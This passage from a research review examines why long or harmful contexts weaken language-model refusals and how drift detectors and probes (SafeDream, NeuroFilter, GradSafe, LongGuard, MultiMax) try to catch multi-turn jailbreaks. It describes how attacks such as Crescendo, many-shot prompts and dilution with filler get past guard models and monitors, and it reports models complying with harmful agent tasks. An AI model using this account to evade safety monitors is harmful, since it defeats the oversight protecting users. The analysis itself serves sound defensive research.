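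Their main tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five characters, including psychopathic, narcissistic and morally nihilistic ones. The questions asked whether the model would say a given statement, and the prompts contained up to 128 example answers that fit the character. The researchers also steered the model along a direction for the same character at various strengths. They fitted the equation to results at some strengths and used it to predict the model's average answers at the others. The predicted and measured answers had a correlation of 0.98. For the number of examples needed for the character to take over, the correlation was 0.97.

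The fit is impressive, but the experiment measured agreement with statements and didn't test requests for harmful help. The equation also treats the probability of the character as equal to the probability of the answer it would give, so the experiment can't show that the model keeps track of a character separately from what it will write next. The effects of examples and steering would add up in the same way if each raised the answer's log-odds through a different mechanism. Steering usually worked in only one layer or a few, and it had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model.

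If a projection of the activations tracks the log-odds and α is 0.5, the equation implies that the gap between the projected activations after 8 and 16 examples should be about 2.8 times the gap between those after 1 and 2. If every example moved the activations equally, the ratio would be 8.

Marks and colleagues apply similar reasoning to training, asking what sort of character would give the answer in each training example. Training a model to write insecure code can make it express hostile aims in unrelated conversations. This doesn't happen if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because writing it is then no longer a sign of malice.

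They also cite *Persona Vectors* (2025), which found that training data, system prompts and examples in the prompt can all shift a model along the same trait directions. This finding is compatible with Chen and colleagues' view that a prompt is a mild form of training. Marks and colleagues instead interpret it by treating training as a kind of evidence about the character.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their model is, and describe a type of jailbreak it doesn't explain well. An automated search can find strings of near-nonsense that make a language model comply, and it is hard to imagine a character who would be more willing to help after reading one. They suspect these strings exploit faults in the network that corrupt its portrayal of the assistant.

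Knowing which character a model is playing may not be enough to predict whether it will refuse. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) gave seven models five personas and tested them against three jailbreaks. The same trait could affect susceptibility quite differently depending on the model and the attack. A theory based on character therefore needs to specify how each character would respond to each kind of request.

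Dai and Patel's results support part of this explanation. If the harmful character and the ordinary assistant would both answer a harmless question, a harmless example is evidence for neither and shouldn't change refusals. OLMo 3.1 32B behaved this way, but in Llama and Gemma, harmless examples strengthened refusals, which would make sense if the model treats ordinary help as slightly more typical of the assistant. Again, the explanation doesn't account for the effect of order, because evidence adds up to the same total in any order. Bigelow and colleagues' prompts contained only examples that fit the character, so their equation wasn't tested on mixtures.

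### A role that changes what directions mean

Lampinen and colleagues offer a different explanation for why the factuality directions reversed during a conversation. They suggest that the conversation cues the model to take on a role and that its representations reorganize to fit that role. An answer that someone in that role would call true then has an activation like those of true answers at the start of the conversation.

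Bigelow and colleagues assume that a direction keeps its meaning while the model's activations move along it. Under the role account, the meaning itself can change, so steering should have different effects under the two accounts. In Bigelow and colleagues' equation, steering adds the same amount to the log-odds in every context, but Lampinen and colleagues found a direction whose effect on Gemma 3 27B reversed after the chakra conversation. The experiments used different models and directions. Steering may have a constant effect when a prompt repeats one kind of example, but not in a more varied conversation.

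If roles explain the movement, it should be quick and reversible, and affect only the subjects on which the role differs from the assistant. After the short "opposite day" prompt, Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. A series of small training steps could hardly cause such a large drop in three exchanges, though a Bayesian could explain it by treating the instruction as very strong evidence.

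The results from longer texts also fit. The readings reversed only on the conversation's own subject, followed the current speaker in the scripted argument, and moved much less after stories than after conversations. If exposure to unusual text were enough to move the readings, stories should have moved them about as much as conversations did.

Lampinen and colleagues say they haven't established the mechanism, and for now the role account is closer to a description than an explanation. It is also easy to apply after the fact, since any reversed reading can be explained by saying that the role has changed. A fairer test would have people read a conversation and write down the role and the claims a speaker in that role would make, before measuring which readings reverse.

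Applying it to refusals is also a guess. If a harmfulness or refusal direction did reverse, a request could appear harmless along that direction because the current role would not object to it.

These two groups disagree partly about words. Lampinen and colleagues avoid saying that the model's beliefs change, because the readings swing back so easily. Bigelow and colleagues use "belief" for the probability the model assigns to a concept, and a probability can also swing back.

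### Safety-relevant text losing influence

Attention divides a fixed total of weight among earlier tokens, so adding text can reduce the share that existing text receives. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens and each gets 20 times the weight of an ordinary token. If the context also has 200 ordinary tokens, the request receives 1,000 of 1,200 units of weight, or 83%. With 20,000 ordinary tokens, it receives about 5%.

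Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, used this kind of argument to explain why chatbots stop following their system prompts. They gave two chatbots instructions and had them talk to each other. Models including LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. The researchers linked this drift to attention decay.

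Earlier text may lose influence as a conversation grows, which could weaken safety rules in a developer's system prompt. This is a less natural explanation for the loss of trained refusals, because the effects of training are in the weights, which don't change as the conversation grows. The text that reveals the harm could still lose influence, a possibility that newer work on guard models examines.

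Guard models classify text as safe or unsafe, usually to screen a chat model's inputs or outputs. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 of them, counting strict and loose settings separately. They placed an unsafe passage inside harmless Wikipedia text, with total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, they also made prompts of the same lengths by repeating the unsafe passage.

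| Average share of unsafe texts detected, from *LongGuard* | About 250 words | About 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe passage surrounded by harmless text | 76.0% | 25.1% |
| Unsafe passage repeated to fill the length | 85.4% | 67.5% |

Detection fell by 51 points when harmless text surrounded the unsafe passage and by 18 points when copies of the passage filled the prompt, so the researchers attribute most of the loss to dilution. Repetition is an imperfect control for length because it gives the classifiers more chances to notice the passage, so length alone may reduce detection by more than 18 points. The classifiers' average accuracy on safe texts hardly changed.

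The researchers then measured attention in six of the guards at the token where the classifier makes its decision. Between the shortest and longest diluted prompts, the text became 128 times longer, but attention to the unsafe passage fell only by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. The models therefore still picked out the passage fairly well, though the gap between their "unsafe" and "safe" scores also shrank.

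The researchers used two interventions to test whether attention caused the failures. When they let the models see only the unsafe passage, detection rose from 47.8% to 70.2%, whereas showing them an equal amount of random filler lowered it to 24.0%. They also multiplied attention to the passage by up to eight in the heads that best picked it out, which raised detection by 6.4 points, while doing the same with random heads had almost no effect. The heads evidently matter, but strengthening them recovered only a small part of the loss.

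*LongGuard* studies guard models, so its findings don't apply directly to chat models. A guard has to find an unsafe passage anywhere in a long text, while a chat model usually receives the harmful request just before it answers. Dilution is a more plausible explanation for Crescendo, where the evidence of harm is spread over many mild messages.

Dilution is a poor explanation for many-shot attacks. The examples in these attacks are harmful, so they resemble the repeated passages more than the Wikipedia filler, and adding more of them should make the harm easier to notice. Dai and Patel's harmless examples did dilute the harmful ones, but they strengthened refusals in Llama and Gemma.

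### Predictions that separate the accounts

All four explanations are consistent with a harmful context weakening refusals, so that finding doesn't show which one is right. They make different predictions about what happens when a researcher changes something else in the prompt. The entries below describe each explanation in its simplest form.

| Change to the prompt | Temporary fine-tuning | Inferring the character | Cueing a role | Loss of influence |
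|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one ordinary request after many harmful examples | Almost no change | Small move back | Large move back, if the request cues the assistant | No move back |
| Put long harmless text before the request | Little effect on refusals | No effect, or slightly stronger refusals | No effect, unless the text suggests a role | Weaker refusals |
| Reorder the same examples | No change | No change | Latest examples matter most | Latest examples matter most |
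| Present the harmful text as a document | Similar effect | Much weaker effect | Much weaker effect | Similar effect |

The most informative test is to make an ordinary request after the harmful examples. In the worked example, 24 harmful examples bring the log-odds of the harmful character to +5. If an ordinary exchange lowered them by 0.5, they would still be +4.5, a probability of 98.9%, so one request should hardly matter. If the activation instead returned to its usual place, neither accumulated evidence nor accumulated training could explain it unless recent text outweighed earlier text.

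The existing results suggest that activations return quickly after context has shifted them. In Lu and colleagues' jailbroken conversation, Qwen's projection on the Assistant Axis recovered after several how-to questions. In Lampinen and colleagues' chakra conversation, a single self-critical exchange moved the readings part of the way back. Chen and colleagues found that a single safe example offset up to 256 harmful ones. None of these results directly tests whether one ordinary message is enough, because the how-to questions came in a series, and requests for self-criticism and examples of refusals are not ordinary messages.

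Long harmless text doesn't generally seem to weaken refusals or move a model away from the assistant end of the axis. Lu and colleagues' coding conversations stayed near that end, and harmless examples had little or no harmful effect in Dai and Patel's four finished models. But these contexts all show an assistant behaving well, so they may actively support refusals. Encyclopedia text would be a better test of dilution because it doesn't show how an assistant behaves.

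The effect of order counts against both additive accounts. Either could explain it by giving more weight to recent text. A Bayesian version could also allow the speaker to change partway through a conversation, but it would then be very close to the role account. The effect of format also counts against the additive accounts. In Liu and colleagues' tests, harmful advice influenced Gemini far more as examples than as documents, but most other models showed little effect, and the tests didn't measure compliance with harmful requests.

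Researchers could run all of these tests on Llama-3.1-8B, which is vulnerable to many-shot attacks and has the most measurements to compare with. They would put the same harmful request after each of four contexts: 16 harmful exchanges, those exchanges plus one ordinary one, the same 16 exchanges presented as a document, and encyclopedia text of equal length. For each prompt they would record the activations on the request and at the assistant-start tokens, and whether the model refuses. If the encyclopedia text moved the activations as far as the harmful exchanges did but the model still refused, much of the measured movement would be a side effect of length.

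## Tests of drift as an early warning

A falling projection could serve as an early warning even if researchers never agree on why it falls. Lu and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea with the Assistant Axis, and other groups have since built detectors that track a model's internal state from turn to turn.

### What an alarm has to achieve

A useful drift alarm goes off before the model first complies with a harmful request. It has to work on conversations unlike those its developers tuned it on, and it can't interrupt many harmless users. It should also outperform a text classifier, which needs no access to activations and therefore works with any model.

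*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines lead time as c − d, where c is the first turn on which the model complies and d is the turn of the first alarm. A lead of zero may still be enough if the detector runs after the user's message arrives but before the model replies, because it can then block the harmful reply on that same turn. A detector that needs to read the reply can't do this.

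Lead time applies only to attacks that take several turns. A many-shot prompt arrives as a single message, so an alarm must come between the end of the prompt and the first word of the answer.

Researchers usually summarize accuracy with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. If three harmful conversations score 5, 3 and 2, and two harmless ones score 4 and 1, the harmful conversation scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67.

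The AUROC doesn't depend on how rare harmful conversations are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of the harmful ones and gives false alarms on 5% of the rest. Among 100,000 conversations, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 90 / 5,085, or about 1.8%. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

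### One turn ahead on the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues tested whether a model's position on the axis after one turn predicts harmful answers on the next. They combined 275 role prompts with 10 harmless questions unrelated to the roles, which gave 2,750 opening turns, and recorded the average projection of each opening reply onto the axis. They then continued each conversation 440 separate times, each time with a different harmful question, such as one about ransomware, which gave 1.21 million second turns.

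The further the opening reply lay from the assistant end, the more often the model gave harmful answers next. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so the projection accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in harm rates. Each harm rate is an average over 440 answers, so sampling noise moves it by only two or three percentage points. Most of the remaining variation therefore probably reflects real differences in harm rates.

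With a correlation of this size, the projection would be a weak alarm. If projections and harm rates were jointly normal, flagging the 10% of opening turns with the lowest projections would catch between 26% and 34% of the 10% with the highest harm rates, while flagging turns at random would catch 10%. Lu and colleagues report the correlation but don't propose a threshold or a false-alarm rate.

The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives harmful answers more often, so distance from the assistant can't fully predict harm. A high projection was more informative, since replies near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. But all these conversations began with a role prompt, so the result may not hold for escalating attacks such as Crescendo.

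The role prompt was also still in the conversation when the harmful question arrived, so it could have caused both the low projection and the harmful answer. Lu and colleagues found that a reply's position depends mostly on the latest message, so without a role prompt to maintain the character, a low projection on turn 5 may do little to predict the reply on turn 6.

A monitor that read only the role prompt could distinguish "demon" from "angel", so the text carries some information that the axis lacks. A direction for a particular trait might recover that information. *Persona Vectors* found that system prompts and examples shift models along trait directions, which suggests that a projection on a malice direction could warn of a malicious answer. To be useful, the projection would need to tell apart two conversations with the same kind of prompt. If it only separated prompts that ask for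 a villain from prompts that don't, a keyword search would do nearly as well.

### Adding up weak evidence over several turns

SafeDream, which Yan and colleagues built for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, uses activations from every turn so far. After each user message, it projects the layer 19 activation onto five directions from the cone-shaped refusal set that Wollschläger and colleagues found. A small network appends 64 learned numbers to these projections, and another network turns the combined list into a risk score r between 0 and 1.

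They then accumulate the scores with CUSUM, a method from 1954 for detecting that a noisy process has changed. At turn t the running total is

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + log(rₜ / (1 − rₜ)) − κ)

where κ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. The total stays near zero while the risk is ordinary and climbs when the risk stays above normal. The alarm goes off when G reaches a threshold A. In this invented example, κ is −3 and A is 5:

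| Turn | Risk score | Log-odds | Running total G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 11.9% | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | 26.9% | −1 | 3 |
| 4 | 50.0% | 0 | 6 |

The alarm goes off on turn 4, although no single turn had a risk above 50%.

When G is high but still below A, as on turn 3, SafeDream also simulates the next three turns. A small transformer predicts how the model's safety state would change, eight times with user messages drawn at random from known attacks and eight times with messages from harmless conversations. If the average simulated total is much higher under attack, the alarm goes off early. The comparison measures how vulnerable the model has become and doesn't predict what this particular user will write.

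Yan and colleagues compared SafeDream with eight other methods on three sets of multi-turn attacks. The table shows some of the results on XGuard-Train, the largest set, which has about 30,000 attack conversations averaging five turns.

| Method tested by Yan and colleagues | AUROC | False alarms | Lead (turns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (reads text) | 0.650 | 22.4% | −0.53 |
| SelfDefend (reads text) | 0.818 | 22.0% | −0.07 |
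| Circuit breakers (changes the model) | 0.845 | 9.4% | 0.25 |
| TARS (changes the model) | 0.895 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| SafeDream | 0.908 | 7.9% | 1.11 |

On the other two sets, SafeDream's lead was 1.20 and 1.06 turns, with false-alarm rates of 6.6% and 8.0%. Without the simulation, the lead on XGuard-Train fell to 0.53 turns. Without CUSUM, the lead rose to 1.49 turns, but the false-alarm rate rose to 13.8%. Simulating only attacks, with no harmless futures for comparison, raised the false-alarm rate to 25.6%.

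Shuffling the turns lowered the detector's AUROC from 0.908 to 0.633, and a version that processed each turn separately scored 0.517, close to chance. The detector seems to respond to how the conversation develops. These results are good evidence that a model's internal states carry a usable signal over time.

The lead of one turn is much less solid because it depends on how compliance is defined. Yan and colleagues had three classifiers judge each reply and counted the model as complying from the first reply that at least two called harmful. If one classifier is enough, the lead becomes −1.53 turns, so the alarm comes about a turn and a half after compliance. If all three must agree, the lead is 1.54 turns. SafeDream was ahead of the other methods under every definition, but its alarm came before compliance only when at least two classifiers had to agree.

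The average is also hard to interpret because the formula gives no value for an attack that never triggers an alarm, and SafeDream missed 11.3% of attacks when tested on XGuard-Train. The attacks come from published collections, and if the replies in them are the original ones, the detector uses Qwen's activations to predict when a different model complied.

The comparison with text classifiers is somewhat unfair. The classifiers classified each turn separately, and WildGuard checked the replies for harm, so it could hardly give a warning before a harmful reply existed. SafeDream has both a memory and access to activations, and the experiment doesn't show which produced the gain.

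Yan and colleagues tested only one model, and they say that new kinds of attack may require retraining. SafeDream also uses directions related to refusal and doesn't measure persona, so its success doesn't show that a model departs from the assistant character before it complies.

An alarm during the harmful answer may be good enough for some uses. *TrajGuard* (2026) tracks activations while the model writes and detected 95% of jailbreaks, adding 5.2 milliseconds per token. It relies on an "unmasking" effect, in which a disguised request looks harmless in the prompt but the activations move towards harmful regions as the model answers. *HARC* similarly found that harmfulness signals that an attack had suppressed in the prompt returned during the response. This kind of alarm gives no turns of advance warning, so the system has to cut the answer off midway.

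### Activation velocity

In *NeuroFilter*, Das and Fioretto (2026) study privacy by looking at how a model's activations change between turns instead of their state at each turn. A language model working as an insurance assistant may need access to someone's medical record, and should share the policy details with an insurance agent but withhold the diagnosis. An attacker can try to extract the diagnosis over many turns without ever asking for it openly.

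If aₜ is the activation after the conversation up to turn t, the activation velocity is

vₜ = aₜ − aₜ₋₁

Das and Fioretto train a linear probe to separate the velocities of attacks from those of harmless conversations. If w is the probe's weight vector, the cumulative drift is

Cₜ = v₁ · w + v₂ · w + … + vₜ · w

and the alarm goes off when C passes a threshold. The name suggests that the detector keeps track of the whole path, but the sum collapses. Suppose the projections on w are 1 before the first message and then 3, 2 and 6. The changes are +2, −1 and +4, which add up to 5, and this is simply the last projection minus the starting one. Das and Fioretto say themselves that C doesn't retain the full path. What sets the method apart from an ordinary probe is that it learns w from changes and subtracts the starting point.

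The detector was trained and tested on simulated 20-turn conversations with an insurance assistant. In GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, it detected every attack within three turns. Llama Guard 4 missed 65% of the attacks on the Qwen model and flagged every harmless conversation. Because this is worse than chance, Llama Guard 4 was probably not classifying what the test measured, which makes it a poor baseline.

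The test set contained at most 40 harmless conversations. Even if none of the 40 triggered a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be about 7%. At that rate, false alarms would far outnumber correct ones if attacks are rare.

The probe detects attacks early, by turn 3 of 20, but it may not be detecting drift. From the first turn, an attacker who wants a diagnosis probably asks for different things than an ordinary insurance agent would, and the probe could pick up that difference even if the activations never drifted gradually. Das and Fioretto also define success in terms of attempted extraction, so a detected attack counts even if the model would never have leaked anything.

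They also tested attack styles that the probe hadn't been trained on, including Crescendo. With the threshold chosen on the original attacks, detection took up to seven turns. With the threshold at zero, the probe detected all the Crescendo attacks within five turns but raised a few more false alarms in one model. On mosaic attacks, which split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, accuracy passed 80% after three turns and peaked above 90% in six models. Those tests covered 900 conversations and many kinds of harm, so they are better evidence than the insurance results.

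The signal doesn't carry over between kinds of harm. A probe that Das and Fioretto trained on general jailbreaks never exceeded 65% accuracy on the insurance task. The directions for insurance and for a similar task about scheduling were nearly perpendicular at every layer. A single "drift" direction therefore seems unlikely to predict every kind of failure, at least for privacy.

### Accuracy in longer and more realistic conversations

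*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested GradSafe, an existing detector developed for single prompts, on dialogue. GradSafe uses gradients instead of activations. It pairs a prompt with the reply "Sure", computes how the model's weights would have to change to make that reply more likely, and measures the cosine similarity between this gradient and the average gradient for a set of unsafe prompts. Sheta and colleagues applied it to a sliding window of user messages and took the highest score in the conversation.

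One test used 537 jailbreak conversations written by people. With windows of three messages on Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC for separating these from harmless conversations was 0.98 when the harmless ones were synthetic and 0.76 when they were 2,000 real ones from WildChat, a public collection of chat logs. The threshold that worked best on the synthetic set gave false alarms on 8.7% of the synthetic conversations and 90.9% of the real ones.

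Some of those false alarms may have been correct, because the researchers found jailbreak templates in the WildChat sample and left them in. The synthetic conversations were also shorter, so realism isn't the only difference. Still, GPT-4o wrote SafeDream's harmless conversations, and any that a classifier flagged were thrown out and rewritten. The 7.9% false-alarm rate on those conversations could be far higher with real users.

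Adding context made the detector worse on Llama, as the AUROCs against the real conversations show:

| Messages scored together, from Sheta and colleagues | Human-written attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Successful Crescendo attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Human-written attacks, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.502 | 0.561 |
| 3 | 0.761 | 0.305 | 0.573 |
| 7 | 0.736 | 0.301 | 0.555 |
| All | 0.738 | 0.316 | 0.591 |

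Sheta and colleagues attribute the decline to dilution, since harmless messages add gradients that point in other directions. But on Qwen the full history worked best, so dilution can't be a general rule. The detector did worst on Crescendo, where its AUROC of 0.3 means it usually ranked a successful attack as safer than an ordinary chat. It read only the user's messages, and in Crescendo the harmful material tends to appear in the model's replies. The result fits Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding that Crescendo conversations look benign in the model's activations.

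Detectors can also improve when they read more of the conversation. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested the same detector on each user message alone and on all the user's messages so far. With the longer history, false alarms fell from 51.2% to 22.0% and missed attacks fell from 6.3% to 4.2%. These percentages are consistent with a small test set of 142 harmful and 82 harmless conversations, but the drop in false alarms is too large to be noise. A false-alarm rate of 22% is still too high for most products.

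A probe trained on single messages can give reversed results on conversations. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested probes that detect whether a model has enough information to answer a question, which isn't a safety task. In three of four models, probes trained on single questions scored between 0.20 and 0.55 on conversations, so some ranked the cases backwards. The probes also classified the information as sufficient one to two turns too early in most conversations. Probes trained on conversations scored 0.925 to 0.935.

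That recovery may reflect the probe learning how far along the conversation was. When the researchers compared turns at the same point in different conversations, a simple model that used only facts about the conversation's design, such as its total length, outperformed the probe by 0.07 to 0.10. A jailbreak detector could learn the same thing, because models comply late in an escalating attack. It would then give false alarms in any long chat. Yan and colleagues reduced this risk by giving their harmless conversations a similar number of turns.

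In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on short inputs because training on long ones would have cost over ten times as much. Standard probes trained this way did badly on long prompts.

The arithmetic of a common probe shows one reason. It scores every token and averages the results:

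score = (w · x₁ + w · x₂ + … + w · xₙ) / n

Suppose a probe averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt, and an attack takes up 50 tokens that score 4 each, while ordinary tokens score −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 1.5, and the probe flags the attack. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens the average is about −0.98, and the probe misses it. Kramár and colleagues replaced the average with a maximum. Their MultiMax probe has several scoring heads and adds up the highest token score from each, so a short attack counts the same however much text surrounds it. But a maximum can only rise as text accumulates, so a very long harmless prompt is more likely to trigger the probe by accident.

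MultiMax improved accuracy on long prompts, and the work led to probes now used in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say that multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks remain only partly solved, and that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Their probes detect harmful content and don't measure persona, but an alarm based on average projections would have the same problem with long prompts. Lu and colleagues average over each reply separately, so at least earlier turns don't dilute the latest one.

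### Activations compared with text

The detectors above have mostly outperformed text classifiers that process one turn at a time. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026), Hu, Salih and colleagues at the security company Zscaler built a stronger text-only classifier. It encodes each turn separately, then uses attention to relate the turns to each other. They trained it on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others.

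The text classifier tested by Hu and colleagues caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks with false alarms on 2.8% of safe conversations, and its AUROC was 0.987. Claude Opus 4.7, prompted to do the same task, caught 78.3% with 5.8% false alarms. When Hu and colleagues replaced the classifier's attention between turns with a simple average, it caught only 75.6%. A detector can therefore use the way a conversation develops from its text alone, without the model's activations.

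These results can't be compared directly with SafeDream's, because the test conversations differ. Many of Hu and colleagues' safe conversations came from different collections than the jailbreaks, so their classifier may partly be separating the collections. They also classify whole conversations up to the last user message. They define the turn on which an alarm would first go off but don't report it in their main results, so the classifier's lead time is unknown.

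The next table applies the published rates to the illustrative case of 100 harmful conversations among 100,000. It shows the scale of the problem but doesn't rank the methods, because their tests differ.

| Detector | Harmful conversations caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheta and colleagues, one message at a time | 51 | 9,990 | 0.5% |
| Yan and colleagues, XGuard-Train | 89 | 7,892 | 1.1% |
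| Claude Opus 4.7, from Hu and colleagues | 78 | 5,794 | 1.3% |
| Hu and colleagues' classifier | 92 | 2,797 | 3.2% |

In the test set for Hu and colleagues' classifier, 42% of the conversations were jailbreaks and 95.9% of the classifier's alarms were correct. The share of correct alarms falls to 3.2% solely because harmful conversations are made rare.

The best-supported advantage of using activations is that a probe adds almost no computation, because the model has already computed them. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes classified prompts about as accurately as Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When they sent Flash the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain, the error was lower than with either method alone, though the error bars are wide.

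A second check of this kind also helps with rare harms. In the illustrative case, a second detector with the same accuracy and independent errors would review all 5,085 alarms and keep 81 correct ones and about 250 false ones, raising precision from 1.8% to about 24%. Two detectors would probably make mistakes on the same odd conversations, so the real gain would be smaller. A developer could also respond to an alarm with something milder than a refusal, such as activation capping, and a false alarm would then affect the user much less.

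## Observations of long sessions and real users

Most activation measurements so far come from conversations that researchers staged or simulated. Studies of real use cover much longer sessions and, in some cases, real harm, but they almost always analyze only what the models wrote. They can show that an assistant's behavior changes, and sometimes how often, but not that a shift in activations caused the change.

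### Coding sessions with thousands of steps

*ContextEcho* collected 57 long sessions between real users and coding agents, which are models that read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. The sessions came from Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. The paper compared 23 models using one session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps.

At 12 points in that session, they copied the conversation, added a question unrelated to the task, recorded the answer and discarded the copy, so no question could affect the rest of the session. The 25 questions included "Are we friends?" and "What's your favorite programming language and why?". Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each answer from 0 to 3, giving a 3 to an answer that disclaimed personal preferences and a 0 to one that simply chose Python.

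They asked the same questions after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure, and calculated

gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

A positive gap means the model sounded less like the usual assistant after the real session. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the session, a gap of 0.83.

The main results use only the five questions about coding. Among the 22 models tested at all 12 points, the gaps ranged from −0.15 to +0.83. Kimi K2.6, tested at only one point, had a gap of +1.00. The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23 models. It was smaller with all 25 questions in every model but one.

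The gap depended on the type of question. Across six models that drifted, it averaged 0.63 for questions about the relationship with the user but 0.09 for questions such as "What is your name?". For plain factual questions, it was zero in 21 of 22 models. So after a long session, the models still identified themselves correctly but were more likely to claim tastes and experiences.

The paper also plots the answers in a "persona space", which it builds by running PCA on six features of the text: hedging phrases, expressive phrases, whether the answer commits to a named favorite, the number of dashes, the number of paragraph breaks, and length. An extra paragraph break can therefore change an answer's position. Lu and colleagues use the same name for an unrelated space built from activations.

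Losing the assistant's tone is also different from losing refusals. None of the 25 questions is a harmful request, and the follow-up tests covered output format and coding, so a model that says it loves Python may still refuse to write ransomware as reliably as before. A model can also stop refusing while keeping the assistant's tone, if Bullwinkel and colleagues are right that Crescendo gets harmful answers from a model that still represents the exchange as benign.

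Even two measures of behavior gave different results. The researchers told four Anthropic models to output one shell command with no introduction. Across three sessions, the models followed this format 17.5 to 52.9 percentage points less often after real text than after filler. Claude Opus 4.1 followed it 17.5 points less often, although the gap in its tone was only −0.05.

These changes came early and didn't build up, so "drift" may be the wrong word for them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single agent step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap after five steps and a gap of 0.68 after 25. Across the 57 sessions, the gap shrank slightly from the first third to the last. Coding agents compact long sessions by replacing older messages with a summary. The 169 compactions changed the gap by only −0.03 on average.

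Shuffled text from the same session, or text from an unrelated session, changed the tone about as much as the real history did. All 23 models in the main comparison read a transcript written by Claude, so for most of them the experiment measured a reaction to another model's style. It didn't test how far each model would move in its own session.

The size of the effect depends on the judge. Claude Sonnet 5's average gap across all 57 sessions was 0.165 with the main judge and 0.037 with a consensus of five judges, about 1% of the scale. The order of the models was more stable, with Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 above Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 under every judge. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, Claude Fable 5.1 had 0.16 and GPT-6 had 0.01, so newer models evidently vary as much as older ones.

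### A reminder as a repair

The researchers also tried to restore the assistant's tone with a short exchange, which they call an A-anchor. One message reminds the model that it is an AI and states, among other things, "You don't have aesthetic preferences". Another asks for a bare shell command and shows an example. The exchange is about 78 tokens long, and they insert it once, after the session and before the question.

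In ten sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, they compared the exchange with unrelated exchanges of the same shape and with a version that repeats the instructions, to see which part of it mattered.

| Text added to the session | Average score (0 to 3) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Unrelated exchange about note headings | 1.90 |
| Unrelated exchange about unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Unrelated exchange about numbered lists | 2.16 |
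| A-anchor | 2.91 |
| Instructions only, before the session and again before the question | 2.99 |

An unrelated exchange recovered part of the score, so some of the recovery comes from having any short, tidy exchange just before the question. The rest is nearly guaranteed, because the reminder tells the model to disclaim preferences and the judge gives full marks for doing so. The result shows that a few lines can override the style of a very long session, much as Chen and colleagues' single refusal overrode hundreds of harmful examples. It gives no reason to think the reminder would make a model refuse harmful requests again once it had stopped.

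In four Anthropic models, the same identity reminder was slightly less effective (by 0.15 to 0.43 points) in the system prompt than in a recent user message. This also fits the pattern that recent text has the most influence.

The study's one test on activations used Qwen 3 32B. A coding session lowered the model's projection on the Assistant Axis published by Lu and colleagues, compared with an empty context. The researchers then steered the model back along the axis at layer 32, by up to 1.5 times the size of the drop. The projection recovered, but the judge's score fell by 0.24.

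This is one of the few direct comparisons of the axis with the assistant's manner after a real session. The researchers conclude that raising the projection didn't restore the tone, and leave open whether the A-anchor works by moving the model along the axis. The test was small, however. They report a correlation of −0.80 between projection and score. If that is across the four steering strengths they used, including zero, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would appear by chance about a third of the time. They also steered only one layer and didn't check whether the steered answers stayed fluent.

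It is also surprising that a coding session lowered the projection, because Lu and colleagues' simulated coding conversations stayed near the assistant end. The difference may arise because *ContextEcho* asks the model about itself, and Lu and colleagues found that such questions lower the projection.

### Agents with padded contexts

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) measured refusals in *When Refusals Fail*, but only through the models' behavior. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark in which an agent is asked to carry out harmful tasks, such as fraud, with simulated tools. They kept only the easiest versions, which come with step-by-step instructions, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. The padding was random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia articles related to the task, or descriptions of other tasks.

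Refusals changed in different directions with random padding after the task:

- GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and nearly 40% with 200,000 tokens. With 800,000 tokens it refused less often again.
- Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% without padding. At 200,000 tokens the rate was about 10% according to the abstract, but half the original rate according to the main text.
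- GPT-5 refused at a consistently high rate.
- DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with up to 50,000 tokens, then much more often near its limit of 128,000.

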